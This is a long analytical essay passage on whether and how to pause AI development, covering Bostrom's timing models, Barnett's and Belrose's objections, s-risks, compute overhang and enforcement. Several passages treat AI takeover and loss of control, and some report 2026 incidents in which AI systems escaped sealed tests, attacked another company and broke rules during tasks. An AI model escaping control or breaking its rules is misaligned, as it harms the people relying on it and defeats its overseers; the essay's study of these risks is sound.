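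Beckers ends the 2017 paper by arguing that if unscrupulous researchers will build AI anyway, a conscientious one who quits changes only who does the work, and so should stay and try to prevent the worst. Christiano gave a related reason for joining OpenAI's board, writing that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and that he hoped to help from inside. One critic replied under his statement that AI companies had already captured much of the safety field. Beckers's advice works only if one person's departure makes no difference and the job doesn't change the person who stays.

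### Limits on means

Some people believe that a great enough evil justifies almost any response. Cassam (2021) quotes Merry Levov, a character in Philip Roth's novel *American Pastoral* who believes the bombing of Vietnam demands something extreme. She plants a bomb that kills a local doctor. Cassam also cites the political scientist Joel Olson, who argued that extremism has sometimes advanced democracy where moderation held it back. Olson had in mind the American abolitionists, who refused to compromise over slavery. Many of them pursued their extreme demands peacefully, and campaigners can likewise call for a total ban on superintelligence without harming anyone.

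Any binding pause needs some coercion. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would threaten violators with prison, much as other laws punish people who handle nuclear material illegally. The Act may be too harsh or aimed at the wrong systems, but legislators would have to vote for it in public, courts could review it, and a later Congress could repeal it. These protections matter more when the evidence is uncertain, because they let people correct a mistake.

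Coercion between states is riskier. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Suppose a strike has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills four billion people, which amounts to 40 million expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, the strike breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. Someone who thinks the lost future makes extinction 1,000 times worse would accept the strike for a reduction of 0.0005 percentage points, which is too small for any intelligence agency to measure.

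Private violence has none of the safeguards of law, and the arithmetic used to justify it is even less reliable. Suppose someone believes that an attack killing ten people would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, and so save 8,000 lives in expectation. The attack could just as easily raise the risk by the same amount, by discrediting everyone who warns about AI or driving research into secrecy. Before counting the ten deaths, it would save 160 lives in expectation if the odds of helping were 51 to 49, and lose 160 if they were 49 to 51. The ten deaths are certain, but nobody can judge the politics of AI precisely enough to know which odds are right.

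Other people could use the same reasoning for the opposite cause. Someone convinced that superintelligence would cure every disease might calculate that each month of delay kills millions, and attack people campaigning for a pause. Wilkinson defends expected value partly as a policy for many people acting separately, but a policy of killing whenever you estimate that the stakes are high enough would permit both attacks. A firm rule against such killing protects people from anyone who makes a mistake in this calculation, however confident they are.

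The main campaign groups accept a rule against violence. PauseAI tells its volunteers to keep their protests peaceful and lawful. Stop AI breaks the law, as when its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices in 2025, but it also describes itself as nonviolent. Wiblin, who fears for his own children's lives, asks people who share his alarm to take jobs that reduce the risk or to speak about it loudly in public.

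## What waiting costs and what it buys

A pause could lead to deaths even if nobody used force to impose it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Each year of delay could therefore fail to prevent or postpone up to 62 million deaths. But that year might also prevent everyone from dying at once. How long it makes sense to wait depends on how quickly waiting makes AI safer and on whose future counts.

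### A delay of ten million years

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom concluded that, from an impersonal view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. Each year of delay wastes starlight that could have supported a vast number of lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades are a tiny fraction of the time available. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million years.

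How much delay a reduction in extinction risk is worth depends on how long the future would last. With Thorstad's constant risk of 20 percent per century, humanity can expect only about 400 more years, so a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth a delay of about four years.

Waiting has dangers even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the others. Suppose the other risks amount to 0.1 percent a year and superintelligence would end them, while the risk from AI is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of AI risk and adds 0.1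 points of other risk, so the total falls. Waiting stops lowering the total risk after about 29 years, when the AI risk has fallen to just under 1 percent.

### Whether AI successors would make up for the loss

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects to using Bostrom's 2003 argument to justify delaying AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but an AI that killed everyone might build one across the galaxy. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all sentient beings has no reason to prefer that its members be human. Barnett therefore thinks the usual case for delay rests on an unstated wish to preserve the human species for its own sake. He compares AIs replacing humans to one human generation replacing the next.

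Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed. But if their deaths are the reason to prevent it, the deaths of people who would die waiting for new medicines have to count as well. He accepts that delay would be rational for people now alive if AI were more likely than not to wipe them out. If the risk is below about 15 percent, he thinks speeding up is better for them.

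One commenter replied that Barnett had no evidence for thinking an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Another argued that AIs would probably not care about the things humans care about, so the universe would be worse by human standards. Barnett answered that the uncertainty applies to both views, and that "human values" is no more neutral a standard than "North American values" would be. Some people accept that they prefer a human future, which is a consistent position, though not one an impartial utilitarian can hold.

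Uncertainty about AI successors supports Barnett's case less than it may seem to. If the future they would create is 90 percent as good as a human one, preventing a takeover saves only a tenth as much value as it would if their future were worthless, but a one-percentage-point cut in the risk is still worth a delay of a million years. A ten-year delay would outweigh that cut only if the AIs' future were at least 99.9999 percent as good as ours. On the impersonal view, the case for delay therefore depends almost entirely on whether their future would be better or worse than a human one. If it would be better, a consistent impersonal utilitarian should welcome the takeover, a conclusion very few people would accept.

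Uncertainty favours delay, since people might use the time to learn whether AI systems are conscious and what they would do with the universe. Barnett instead advises suspending judgement until there is better evidence. His call for consistency is stronger, because anyone who dismisses deaths in this decade by pointing to trillions of future lives should explain why those lives have to be human. He allows that an impartial argument for delay could work if AIs would not be conscious, or if misaligned AI would cause immense suffering.

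### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view for future work and sets aside several matters he calls "arcane", including the moral status of digital minds. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during it but will also die without it. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use.

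His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person now alive has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and someone who faced that risk forever would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

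(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

### How long to wait for safer AI

In practice, people can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom therefore adds a risk that falls by a fixed proportion each year. Someone deciding whether to wait another year compares the fall in that risk with the chance of dying before the launch. While the risk is high, even a modest proportional cut removes many percentage points. As it shrinks, each further year removes less, but people keep dying at the same rate. His formula implies launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

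(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and m₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The speed of safety progress is r, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. In that case people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6 percent. The table gives this limit for several rates of progress, then the best delay for various starting risks.

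| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 97.1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| **1 percent** | 69.3% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31.4 years |
| **10 percent** | 18.6% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| **50 percent** | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
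| **90 percent** | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

This table corrects the published figure of 14.3 years to 31.4. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the error, according to the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula confirms the correction.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, another year of waiting barely lowers the risk, so people may as well accept it while they are still alive to benefit. When progress is fast, they should wait for a much lower risk, but that takes only a year or two. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate. With a starting risk of 50 percent, for example, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent, and less than two years if it falls by 90 percent.

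The first of these results, an immediate launch at 50 percent risk, follows from assuming that safety research is nearly useless and that everyone will soon die anyway. It does not mean that the danger is acceptable in any ordinary sense.

### How many people die while they wait

The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay because it converts an average of 40 remaining years into a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year for everyone, regardless of age. With eight billion people, that would be 200 million deaths a year. The real figure is about 62 million, or just under 0.8 percent of the population, because most people are young or middle-aged and deaths are concentrated among the old.

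Correcting the formula to use the real death rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. People should then launch once the risk is down to about 6 percent, instead of 18.6 percent. The best delay is actually somewhat shorter than 11 years because people now alive would age in the meantime, but it is still far longer than 8 months.

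The same formula explains much of the gap between the person-affecting and impersonal views. On the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, the loss from a year's delay is the share of them who die that year. The impersonal view counts all future people, so little is lost when one generation replaces another, and the main danger is that humanity will die out for some other reason during the wait. Replacing the yearly death rate with a 0.1 percent risk of extinction from other causes gives the 29-year delay in the earlier example.

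### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people value benefits less the further off they are, which economists call discounting. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice the value of an ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much. In the simple choice between building it now and never building it, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 44 percent.

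The delays grow as a result. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's answer changes from no delay to a 29-year delay. If the risk doesn't fall, his answer changes from launching immediately to never launching.

Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after a successful launch would be far better as well as longer, an impatient person doesn't want to wait for it. At the same 3 percent discount rate, making life after launch twice as good removes the 29-year delay. Further improvements eventually hardly matter, because someone who already cares almost entirely about reaching the new era just wants the best chance of getting there.

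Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by letting each extra year add a little less value than the one before, at a rate taken from studies of how people value their health. The result is somewhat more cautious: if the risk that everyone dies starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people wait 8.4 years and then launch at a risk of about 21 percent.

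### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can examine it, test it in confinement and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers finish the easier work.

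In one of his scenarios, AGI becomes available in five years, and until then the risk falls by 5 percent a year. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The risk therefore drops by almost half in the first 16 months with the finished system, but what remains drops by only about 23 percent over the following five years. This makes the best pause between having AGI and deploying it short: about 9 months if launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, 16 months at 50 percent, and just over two years at 80 percent.

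Bostrom summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to pause briefly before launching it. Reaching AGI sooner would benefit many people in this scenario, because the most productive safety work would start sooner. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 16 months and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. At the default pace, developers would launch five years later, at a risk of about 20 percent.

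The first half of the slogan depends on the inflated death rate. With a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, a person has a 72 percent chance of living to see a successful launch under the fast plan and a 68 percent chance under the slower one. With the real death rate, the chances are 73 percent under the fast plan and 76 percent under the slower one. The slower plan also remains better with all of Bostrom's other assumptions about discounting, quality and caution unchanged. This undermines the case for launching five years sooner, but early access to AGI could still be useful, because developers could get there quickly and then pause for longer.

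The second half of the slogan is easier to defend. It is consistent with Amodei's view that halting work does more good once models are capable enough to reveal their dangers. It is also a problem for anyone who cites Bostrom against pausing in general, because if forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are roughly right, the stage at which his argument supports a pause is close. In the scenario where AGI is already available, the best pause is about 16 months at a risk of 20 or 50 percent, and more than six years at 80 percent.

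He also models safety tests, which help because developers can respond to the results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In the five-year scenario, when developers don't know how dangerous their system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause by two years because reassuring results allow an earlier launch. The modeled tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and they are worth having only if the people in charge would stop after a bad result.

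People would lose less by waiting if medicine advanced without AGI. If they could already expect to live 1,400 years by the time AGI became available, the best pause at a 50 percent starting risk in the five-year scenario would increase from 16 months to over six years. Someone who discounted the future by 1.5 percent instead of 3 and faced an 80 percent starting risk would wait 22 years.

### Whose operation it is

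The surgery comparison is incomplete because eight billion patients would have the same operation at the same time. Bostrom recognises that their interests conflict, because those who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. He argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier.

Someone could object that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so protecting the young from an early death matters more. On that view, the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that extra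 years matter to old people, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, also objected in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a count of healthy years leaves out things existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another critic called it sociopathic to treat human extinction as no worse than the deaths it involves. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a sounder moral outlook, and that he was not defending it as the whole truth. He thinks it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately. He also noted that people care about their parents as well as their children, which is a reason for an earlier launch.

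A little concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One reader assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a 20 percent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and could still expect 1,008 more years of life instead of 1,120. The wait was at least four years for every combination of risk and progress in the basic model. This sacrifice is less painful than most others asked of people in this debate, because it comes out of a lifespan that nobody has yet.

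### What the 97 percent does and doesn't mean

The most serious dispute was about the 97 percent figure. In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. One commenter pointed out that, under the simple model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because some people would survive to have descendants.

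Bostrom answered that the model shows only that, given its assumptions, a launch at any risk below 97 percent raises life expectancy. It was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable". The model ignores how the gains and losses are distributed and the declining value of extra years, so he went on to build more complicated models. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same.

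That defence of the arithmetic is fair, but the commenter's comparison still shows why life expectancy alone is a poor guide to policy, since an average can rise while nearly everyone dies. The later models reduce this problem but don't remove it, because launching still comes out as the recommended choice in some cases where the risk is 20 percent or more.

Another commenter objected that the 1,400 years were arbitrary, and that with a million or a billion years the answer would nearly always be to launch immediately. Bostrom conceded that the number was somewhat arbitrary but denied the conclusion for his fuller models. He could have denied it for the basic timing model too. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the launch limit only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because a longer life adds equally to the loss from missing the launch and the loss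 from dying in it.

Who would get the longer life matters much more. In the models, everybody gets it, but one commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest risk worth taking would be roughly 1 in 80,000.

Several readers objected that people might defeat ageing without superintelligence, or preserve their bodies at low temperature in the hope of revival. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. He also hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which he took as another reason to start any pause as late as possible. He shows how better medicine would lengthen the best delay and says it could change the result considerably, but he gives no probability that it will arrive.

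In a model that counts only living people, the launch would still come eventually, because the risk keeps falling until it reaches the limit. One reader had feared that the model's answer would be the same each year, so the launch would never come. But Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons for waiting another few decades.

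### Trading lives for growth

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), but with wealth as the main reward. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

Suppose, in a model similar to Jones's, that AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, carries a 1 percent yearly risk of killing everyone, and can be switched off for good at any time. Without it, the economy doesn't grow. People value a year of life at six times what they spend in it. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their welfare, they should run the AI for 40 years. This would carry a one in three chance of extinction and make them about 55 times richer if they survived.

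If extra money loses its value faster, so that even infinite wealth would add only a sixth to the value of life today, people should switch the AI off after about four and a half years. By then they would have accepted a risk of roughly 4 percent and become about 57 percent richer, and further wealth would not justify the added risk of death. Two planners who agree about the growth rate and the danger could therefore differ by decades about when to stop.

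In Jones's model, the extinction risk worth accepting rises sharply if AI also reduces ordinary death rates. A third car adds little to a rich person's life, but another healthy year is worth as much as ever, or more. The strongest person-affecting argument against a long pause is therefore that it would delay medical progress. Faster growth alone is a weak reason for people in rich countries to risk their lives, though someone in poverty may have much more to gain from it.

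In a 2025 follow-up, Jones asked how much people should spend on making AI safer. Under most of the assumptions he tried, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even with no weight on future generations. That spending could make a pause of a given length more productive, since delay alone doesn't solve any technical problem.

### When failure is worse than death

All of these models count a failed launch as death and nothing worse. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought this was the paper's main mistake, because AI that was almost aligned, or aligned only with a few powerful people, might leave everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another commenter noted that technology able to cure every disease would also make it possible to inflict fates much worse than any known today.

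Adding such outcomes to the simple model takes one more term. As an illustration, suppose that 1 percent of failures are worse than death by 1,000,000 life-years for each person. This means that the suffering in them is as bad as a million ordinary years of life are good. The average failure is then worse than death by 10,000 life-years, and launching is better than never launching only if

(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 10,000 > 40

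If 1 in every 100 failures is worse than death, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 percent to about 12 percent. In the timing model, where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch also rises from 8 months to about 21 years, when the risk is down to 2.3 percent.

These results depend completely on the invented inputs, as other choices show.

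| Share of failures worse than death | How much worse, in life-years per person | Average loss beyond death | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 0 | 97.1% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90.7% |
| **1 in 100** | 100,000 | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| **1 in 100** | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11.9% |
| **1 in 10** | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1.3% |

Only the average loss matters in this calculation, so a rare, extreme outcome can count the same as a more common, milder one. If the worst failures meant losing a million life-years, the limit would stay within ten percentage points of 97 percent only if fewer than about 1 in 6,000 failures were that bad. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the true share is above or below that.

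The calculation should also include extremely good outcomes. If 1 percent of successful launches gave everyone a million good years, while 1 percent of failures were as bad as before, the limit would rise from 12 to about 53 percent. Someone who gives suffering extra weight would set the limit lower, and someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering would ignore the good outcomes.

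The calculation also assumes that every launch that avoids catastrophe turns out well for the people alive. But "success" in these models means only that AI doesn't kill everyone and delivers its medical benefits, and a cruel government could still control it. If 1 in 1,000 successful launches led to an outcome worse than death by a million life-years, the limit in the original illustration would fall from 12 percent to about 3. If 1 in 100 did, launching would be worse than never launching even with no risk of losing control. A regime could also become permanent with weaker AI, so a fair comparison would have to subtract the dangers of never launching too.

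## Whether a pause lowers both kinds of worst-case risk

In Bostrom's models, waiting makes AI less likely to kill everyone but doesn't change what people do with an AI that works. A real pause could also change how people use it. It might give a country time to protect itself against coups carried out with AI, or give a government the powers it needs to carry one out.

### How the two risks add up

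Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that humans lose control of superintelligence, and a pause would cut it to 10 percent. The chance of human control then rises from 80 to 90 percent. Some share of the futures under each kind of control are worst cases, so the total risk is

Total risk = (chance of AI control × AI share) + (chance of human control × human share)

The table uses invented shares.

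| Worst cases among AI-controlled futures | Worst cases among human-controlled futures | Total risk without a pause | Total risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 percent** | 1 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent |
| **3 percent** | 1 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.2 percent |
| **1 percent** | 3 percent | 2.6 percent | 2.8 percent |

The change in total risk is the 10 points of probability that the pause moves, multiplied by the difference between the shares. If the shares are equal, halving the chance of losing control leaves total risk unchanged, and if the share is larger under human control, the pause raises total risk. Without knowing which share is larger, we can't tell whether this effect is good or bad.

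But the shares can change too. Suppose human-controlled futures are the more dangerous kind at first, and people use the pause to improve their institutions, so that the share for human-controlled futures falls from 3 to 2 percent. The total risk then falls from 2.6 to 1.9 percent. Even a fall in the human share to just under 2.8 percent would lower the total. If instead AI control is the more dangerous, and enforcing the pause raises the human share from 1 to 1.3 percent, the total rises from 1.4 to 1.47 percent. Humans stay in control in most of the futures in this example, so small changes in how people behave affect the total risk as much as a large change in who is in control.

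The effect of a pause on extinction risk is much clearer, since extinction is probably a good deal more likely under AI control than under human control. If half of AI-controlled futures and 1 percent of human-controlled ones ended in extinction, the pause would cut the total risk from 10.8 to 5.9 percent. The share of human-controlled futures ending in extinction would have to rise from 1 to more than 6.4 percent to cancel that reduction. Someone who mainly fears extinction can therefore support a pause while knowing little about its side effects, but someone who mainly fears s-risks needs to know a lot about them.

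### Whether safety research would improve

All these figures depend on the assumption that a pause makes losing control less likely. Nora Belrose denied this in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, which Vinding recommends. She argued that safety researchers make progress by testing ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes, and that a pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before 2020, she pointed out, they had no general-purpose AI to study, so they relied on theory. In her view, most of it turned out to be useless or misleading.

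This objection is much weaker now because researchers already have systems that can break out of a sealed test and attack another company, which is the sort of behaviour they most need to study. If a pause began today, they could keep studying those systems but not stronger ones.

Belrose was also optimistic about AI training. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which parents and teachers can't do with a child's brain. Training adjusts those numbers toward whatever earns a better score. She thought it would almost certainly remove a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan wouldn't help the AI score well. The 2026 incidents count against this to some extent, because OpenAI had full access to the numbers inside its agents and the agents still broke rules while carrying out their tasks. Being able to change a system helps only if developers know what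 to change, and training may strengthen a bad habit that raises the score.

Carlsmith argues in his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety work takes time even if AI systems do most of it. He works at Anthropic, but the essay gives his own views. He says that if humanity needs a long delay to survive some realistic scenarios, people who oppose any delay are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He expects the first few years of extra time to be the most valuable and wants researchers to spend them studying actual AI systems, which would be impossible if all AI work stopped. Some pessimists would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, but Carlsmith notes that the enhanced researchers would probably have to study real AI systems eventually.

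Better safety research would mostly make AI-controlled outcomes less likely, and even there the benefit for s-risks is uncertain because of near misses, in which AIs escape control but care about minds in some distorted way. Suppose research halves the chance of losing control from 20 to 10 percent, but near misses raise the share of AI-controlled futures that are worst cases from 3 to 6 percent. If 1 percent of human-controlled futures are also worst cases, the total risk of a worst case rises from 1.4 to 1.5 percent.

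Worst-case outcomes in which humans control the AI depend more on political preparation. Legislators could use a pause to require that military AI refuse illegal orders, or to give courts and opposition parties a way to inspect it. Carlsmith thinks extra time might help countries fit AI into their existing checks and balances. He adds that a government unconvinced by warnings about misalignment might still join a pause because it fears that a rival will use AI to gain military supremacy. But even a longer pause would not guarantee these safeguards, because legislatures could waste the extra time.

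### The jump when a pause ends

The best-known technical objection to a pause is compute overhang. AI improves through both better algorithms and better hardware. If chips keep improving while training is on hold, developers can use all the accumulated computing power at once when the pause ends, and the next model may be far more capable than the last.

*Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, gives this as one reason a six-month pause might leave the world worse off. The debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a six-month pause, although many people had signed the letter asking for one. Most participants thought AI companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway.

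Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, hardware improvements alone would let developers buy 16 times as much computing power per dollar after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. The increase over a short pause would be much smaller, about 15 percent in six months and 74 percent in two years.

Better algorithms could matter more than better hardware. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year pause, developers would need only an eighth as much. Combined with better hardware, this would be equivalent to having about 14 times the computing power. A two-year pause in training would therefore lead to a large jump afterwards unless algorithmic research also stopped, in which case the jump would be modest.

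A jump would make AI-controlled outcomes more likely because people would have less time to notice and correct a misaligned system before a stronger one arrived. It could also make human-controlled outcomes worse, because the first company or government to use the accumulated hardware might suddenly be far ahead of everyone else, which would make it easier to seize power.

Governments could reduce the jump by lifting a pause in stages or by limiting the supply of chips and data centers. Belrose doubted they would phase it out carefully, because she expected lifting the pause to be a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. She also thought hardware would be hard to restrict because so many industries use it. The proposed moratorium on data centers shows that some American politicians are willing to try, though a moratorium in one country wouldn't stop construction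 in others.

### Rivals catching up, and development moving elsewhere

A pause also gives other developers time to catch up. By Carlsmith's figures, a group that ignored the pause and had a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. These figures depend on how quickly algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed to reach a given capability. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the first group might need anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. But automated research could speed up progress. If it doubled the usual pace, the first group would catch up in about 13 months.

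Belrose expected that a pause in some Western countries would push work to countries with weaker rules. The researchers who cared least about safety would be the most likely to join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and illegal projects could rent computers abroad, which would make losing control more likely. Some advocates of a pause answer that it hardly matters who builds superintelligence if nobody can control it. This is a fair reply for AI-controlled outcomes, provided alignment really is that hard, but it doesn't address human-controlled outcomes, where it matters a great deal whether the winner is a democracy or a dictatorship. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

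Many pause advocates want an international agreement, which would avoid some of these problems. One argument for seeking it soon is that China is behind in advanced chips, so it would give up less of an advantage by freezing now than it might in a few years. Critics reply that every country could gain enormously by cheating.

Carlsmith thinks the incentives may favor restraint more than they seem to. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, joining the race cuts the chance of extinction from 60 to 50 percent, but if the rival is holding back, rushing raises it from 10 to 50 percent. Each country does best by doing what the other does, so a government that announces its rival will never cooperate may bring about the race it fears. This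 gives diplomats a basis for negotiating restraint, but only if both governments believe in the danger, because a leader who considers extinction from AI a fantasy will rush whatever the rival does.

### Who would enforce it

A pause is most likely to make human-controlled outcomes worse through its enforcement. Belrose fears that a global pause would need institutions powerful enough to raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a writer describes growing more cautious about pauses after talking informally with an opponent of pauses who objects to giving governments and committees more power.

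Carlsmith thinks this worry is manageable within one country. The agency that certifies aircraft doesn't build or fly them, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or reject a company's safety evidence without controlling any AI. Companies could go on competing and keep their methods secret from each other.

No neutral agency of this kind exists between countries. If the United States asked an international body to approve its next model, the inspectors would need to see how the model works, and some might pass the details to China. The countries could avoid this by sharing all their research, building AI in one joint project, or letting a single dominant country decide. But the country in the lead would be reluctant to share everything, and the other two options would concentrate power. Carlsmith considers concentrated power one of the main ways that slowing AI could do more harm than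 good.

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that the world has mostly contained nuclear weapons without a global dictatorship. The comparison works fairly well for chips. A few companies make the most advanced ones with rare and expensive equipment, and large data centers are hard to hide, so inspectors could look for them much as they look for uranium enrichment plants. The comparison works badly for algorithms, which a small team can improve in an ordinary office. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was doing so would require far more frightening surveillance than tracking chips would.

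A pause that relied on controlling chips alone would therefore create less danger of tyranny, but it would become less effective each year as algorithms improved. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could make it work for at least a few years. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and setting dates on which their powers expire. The danger of tyranny from a pause also has to be weighed against that from unrestrained AI development, which could itself give a company or a government overwhelming power with no set end date.

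### Indefinite and conditional pauses

Pauses sometimes last longer than intended. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear plants that became a complete phase-out. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a permanent treaty banning most such tests. But scientists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, soon ended.

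In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He thought a temporary pause might tend to become permanent because nobody can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, so a demand for proof of safety might never be met. A longer pause would also mean a bigger jump when it ended, which would give people another reason not to end it.

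Enforcement would also get harder over time. Barnett estimated that people might eventually be able to train an AI as capable as a human with computing power that cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, a decade of ordinary hardware progress might cancel the increase. Enforcing the ban would then require watching nearly everyone who owned a powerful computer. One supporter of a conditional pause answered that governments could also ban research on better chips and algorithms, and that this would be easier than building a world police state. A research ban would help with chips, because chip factories are easy to find, but enforcing it for algorithms would still require watching people who owned powerful computers.

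Barnett agreed that even a global police state could be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He didn't think the evidence came close to showing that, since the arguments were abstract and the AI models of the time mostly behaved well. The break-ins and escapes of 2026 supply some of the evidence he found missing. They make a stronger case for a pause of a few years than for anything permanent, because they show that AI agents break rules but not that the problem can't be fixed.

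Some conditional pauses would begin only when tests show that AI has become dangerous. In one version from 2023, developers would have to stop once a model could carry out, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own. They could continue only after showing that doing so wouldn't lead to disaster. Supporters preferred this to an immediate halt because researchers would have more capable models to study, the public would have clearer evidence of danger, and people who disagree about AI in general could still agree not to build a system that fails such a test.

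The main objection is that governments move slowly, so a treaty negotiated after tests detect the danger could come too late. A pause advocate who commented on Belrose's essay therefore wanted governments to start immediately by monitoring computing power, making clear that existing laws apply to AI, and committing to international rules. These steps would make a pause possible. Carlsmith calls this sort of preparation "building the brakes". He imagines repeated checks at each new level of capability instead of a single pause that ends when somebody declares the problem solved. He also warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, since other dangers continue while people wait.

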